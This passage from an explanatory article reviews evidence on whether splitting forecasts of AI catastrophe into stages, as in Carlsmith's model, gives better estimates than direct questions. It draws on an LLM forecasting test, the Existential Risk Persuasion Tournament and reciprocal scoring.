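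They also suggest running a small pretest to check whether people agree more about the factors, and about their product, than about the direct answer. A researcher could do this for Carlsmith's premises. But agreement would not rule out a shared error, and errors in estimating six premises about the same technology seem unlikely to be independent.

### The sceptics' case

*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a LessWrong post, argues that research on the method lags behind its popularity. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how few studies in the previous 25 years had compared split-up forecasts with a control group. They wrote that many proposals rested on "an act of faith".

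The 2006 review did find that splitting up a task sometimes helped. People extrapolated a series of figures better when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. When several special events had disturbed the figures, people also did better if they estimated the effect of each one. The LessWrong post objects that these tasks are very different from multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that splitting up a task can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired. Both could easily happen with AI, where few forecasters have had to judge how likely a system that has done a trillion dollars of damage is to disempower humanity.

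The post proposes a small trial in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, using either stages or an ordinary method, chosen at random. Working in parallel, they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

One commenter thought that positive findings would be confounded with effort, because people who have to answer several questions think for longer. The fixed 20 minutes in the proposed trial would help with this. Another suspected that forecasters given other people's stages might do worse than if they had used that time on subproblems of their own, which would have suited their way of thinking better. A third pointed to sports betting, where it seems natural to estimate a team's chance of winning a tournament from its chance in each match. Like Kaufman's website visitors, that is a favourable case for a chain.

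### A test with language models

Language models can answer enough questions for researchers to detect small differences between forecasting methods. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases, government decisions and economic figures. They used 500 of these to test whether subquestions improve forecasts.

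The test had four steps:

1. GPT-5 researched each main question on the web.
2. An AI agent wrote a few subquestions that seemed informative about the main one.
3. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion.
4. Gemini 3 Pro gave a final probability for the main question, after reading all the research and the forecasts for the subquestions.

For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro also answered the main questions using only the research from the first step.

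| Measure | Without subquestions | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Refinement, or separating events that happen from those that don't (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The subquestions improved the Brier score by about 6%. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, which is suggestive but just short of the usual 95% standard. The whole gain came from better calibration, while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

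No formula combined the answers, so this did not test multiplication. Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to use the subforecasts if they were helpful but not to anchor on them too much. The subquestions also did not form a chain. The model that answered them was not given the main question, and each subquestion had to make sense by itself, so none was conditional on the others having come true. Such answers are more like background information than like Carlsmith's premises.

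The effort problem applies here too, because the forecasts with subquestions drew on more research, most of it done two days later. A fairer comparison would base the other forecasts on the same amount of extra research into the main question.

The results also suggest that the four-person trial proposed on LessWrong would be too small. If people's Brier scores vary as much from question to question as Gemini 3 Pro's did, the scores of two groups of 35 forecasts would have to differ by about 0.1 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That is more than ten times the difference in this test.

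### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Skilled forecasters have also made many direct forecasts of AI catastrophe. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. FRI offered prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy. The median forecasts for AI were:

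| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and that they feared embarrassment less because nobody could check such distant forecasts soon.

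These were direct questions, though some people may have used stages to answer them. One participant later recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's model. The tournament's figures may therefore combine the two methods.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

For questions about the years after 2030, FRI's tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Each person gave their own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts.

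*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might encourage honest work. Suppose three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without any research. But if two of them know that the third always does the research, and that careful research leads to one answer, they can win only by doing the research too.

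Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group.

They also say it could fail because forecasters who expect their peers to be biased have a reason to copy the bias, and those with private information have a reason to leave it out of their forecasts. Large teams that share information reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

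Reciprocal scoring cannot show whether stage-wise or direct estimates are better. If direct questions lead nearly everyone to overestimate small risks, the people who share that error will predict each other well and get high scores. People who share an error caused by splitting the question into stages will also score well.

In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though that group included only five experts. FRI thinks this could justify giving more weight to low estimates if the scores reflect accuracy. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they may know each other's views because their community is small and often discusses forecasts.

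### Checking the short-run questions

Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

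This does not show that the experts are right about extinction. People's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Simply predicting no change also beat the typical individual, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Skill at such questions may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a sudden, unprecedented event.

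The misses are relevant to the early stages of a path to catastrophe, such as whether powerful AI arrives by 2070. How much they should raise the final estimate depends on the later stages, which can be roughly gauged from a survey taken after the tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in that survey gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. The same people had directly forecast a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

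The first two figures multiply to 0.13%, so the other 0.095% must come from futures without AGI by 2070. This is coherent, since AGI could arrive later and weaker AI could also be dangerous. If these superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. Doubts about AI progress therefore explain only part of the difference between the two groups.

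Even the 1% is hard to interpret. The survey question was about the probability of human extinction, with no requirement that AI cause it. The tournament's superforecasters had also put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%. Anyone who took the question literally may therefore have meant that AGI would make almost no difference to that risk.

### Direct and stage-wise figures side by side

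The tournament's direct forecasts are the obvious comparison for the stage-by-stage estimates from Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report. The table also includes forecasts from the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration, most of whom were superforecasters.

| Forecasters | Event | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Direct | 0.38% |
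| Sceptics in the collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Direct | 0.12% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters, 2022 | All six premises by 2070 | Product of medians | 0.9% |
| The same people | All six premises by 2070 | Median of products | 0.14% |

One stage-by-stage figure is higher than both direct figures, and the other lies between them. How a researcher combines the answers therefore affects the result more here than whether the questions were split into stages.

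Matching the dates helps a little. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so a forecast for 2070 should fall between the two. The median of products is within that range, but the product of medians is far above it.

But the two forecasts still cover different events. The tournament's extinction question leaves out disempowerment that people survive, which lowers the direct forecast, but it includes routes to extinction outside Carlsmith's path, which raises it. Without knowing the size of each effect, nobody can tell how far apart the forecasts would be if both methods were equally accurate.

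A similar problem affects the 14% that FRI lists for Carlsmith beside the tournament's 2.13% for AI killing a tenth of humanity. The 14% is the product of the probabilities he gives his first four premises, the last of which is that AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage. They could do that much damage without killing anyone.

The choice of forecasters can affect an estimate more than the choice of method. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in the collaboration who were worried about AI gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, more than 150 times the sceptics' figure for the same direct question. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe.

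Superforecasters also disagree with one another when the format is nearly the same. Good Judgment's medians for AGI by 2070 and for a later catastrophe multiply to 2.4%. The tournament's superforecasters gave 13% and 3% for similar questions, which multiply to 0.4%. Good Judgment's definition of catastrophe was broader. Its group also answered in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and about half a year after the tournament's forecasts closed.

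None of these projects randomly assigned forecasters to stage-wise or direct questions about AI catastrophe. To measure how much the format alone changes the answer, a tournament would have to draw both groups from the same pool, give them the same time, and ask one group for a probability for each of the six premises and the other for the probability that all six hold. To learn which format gives more accurate answers, the tournament could also ask both groups to forecast shorter chains of events whose outcomes will be known within a few years.
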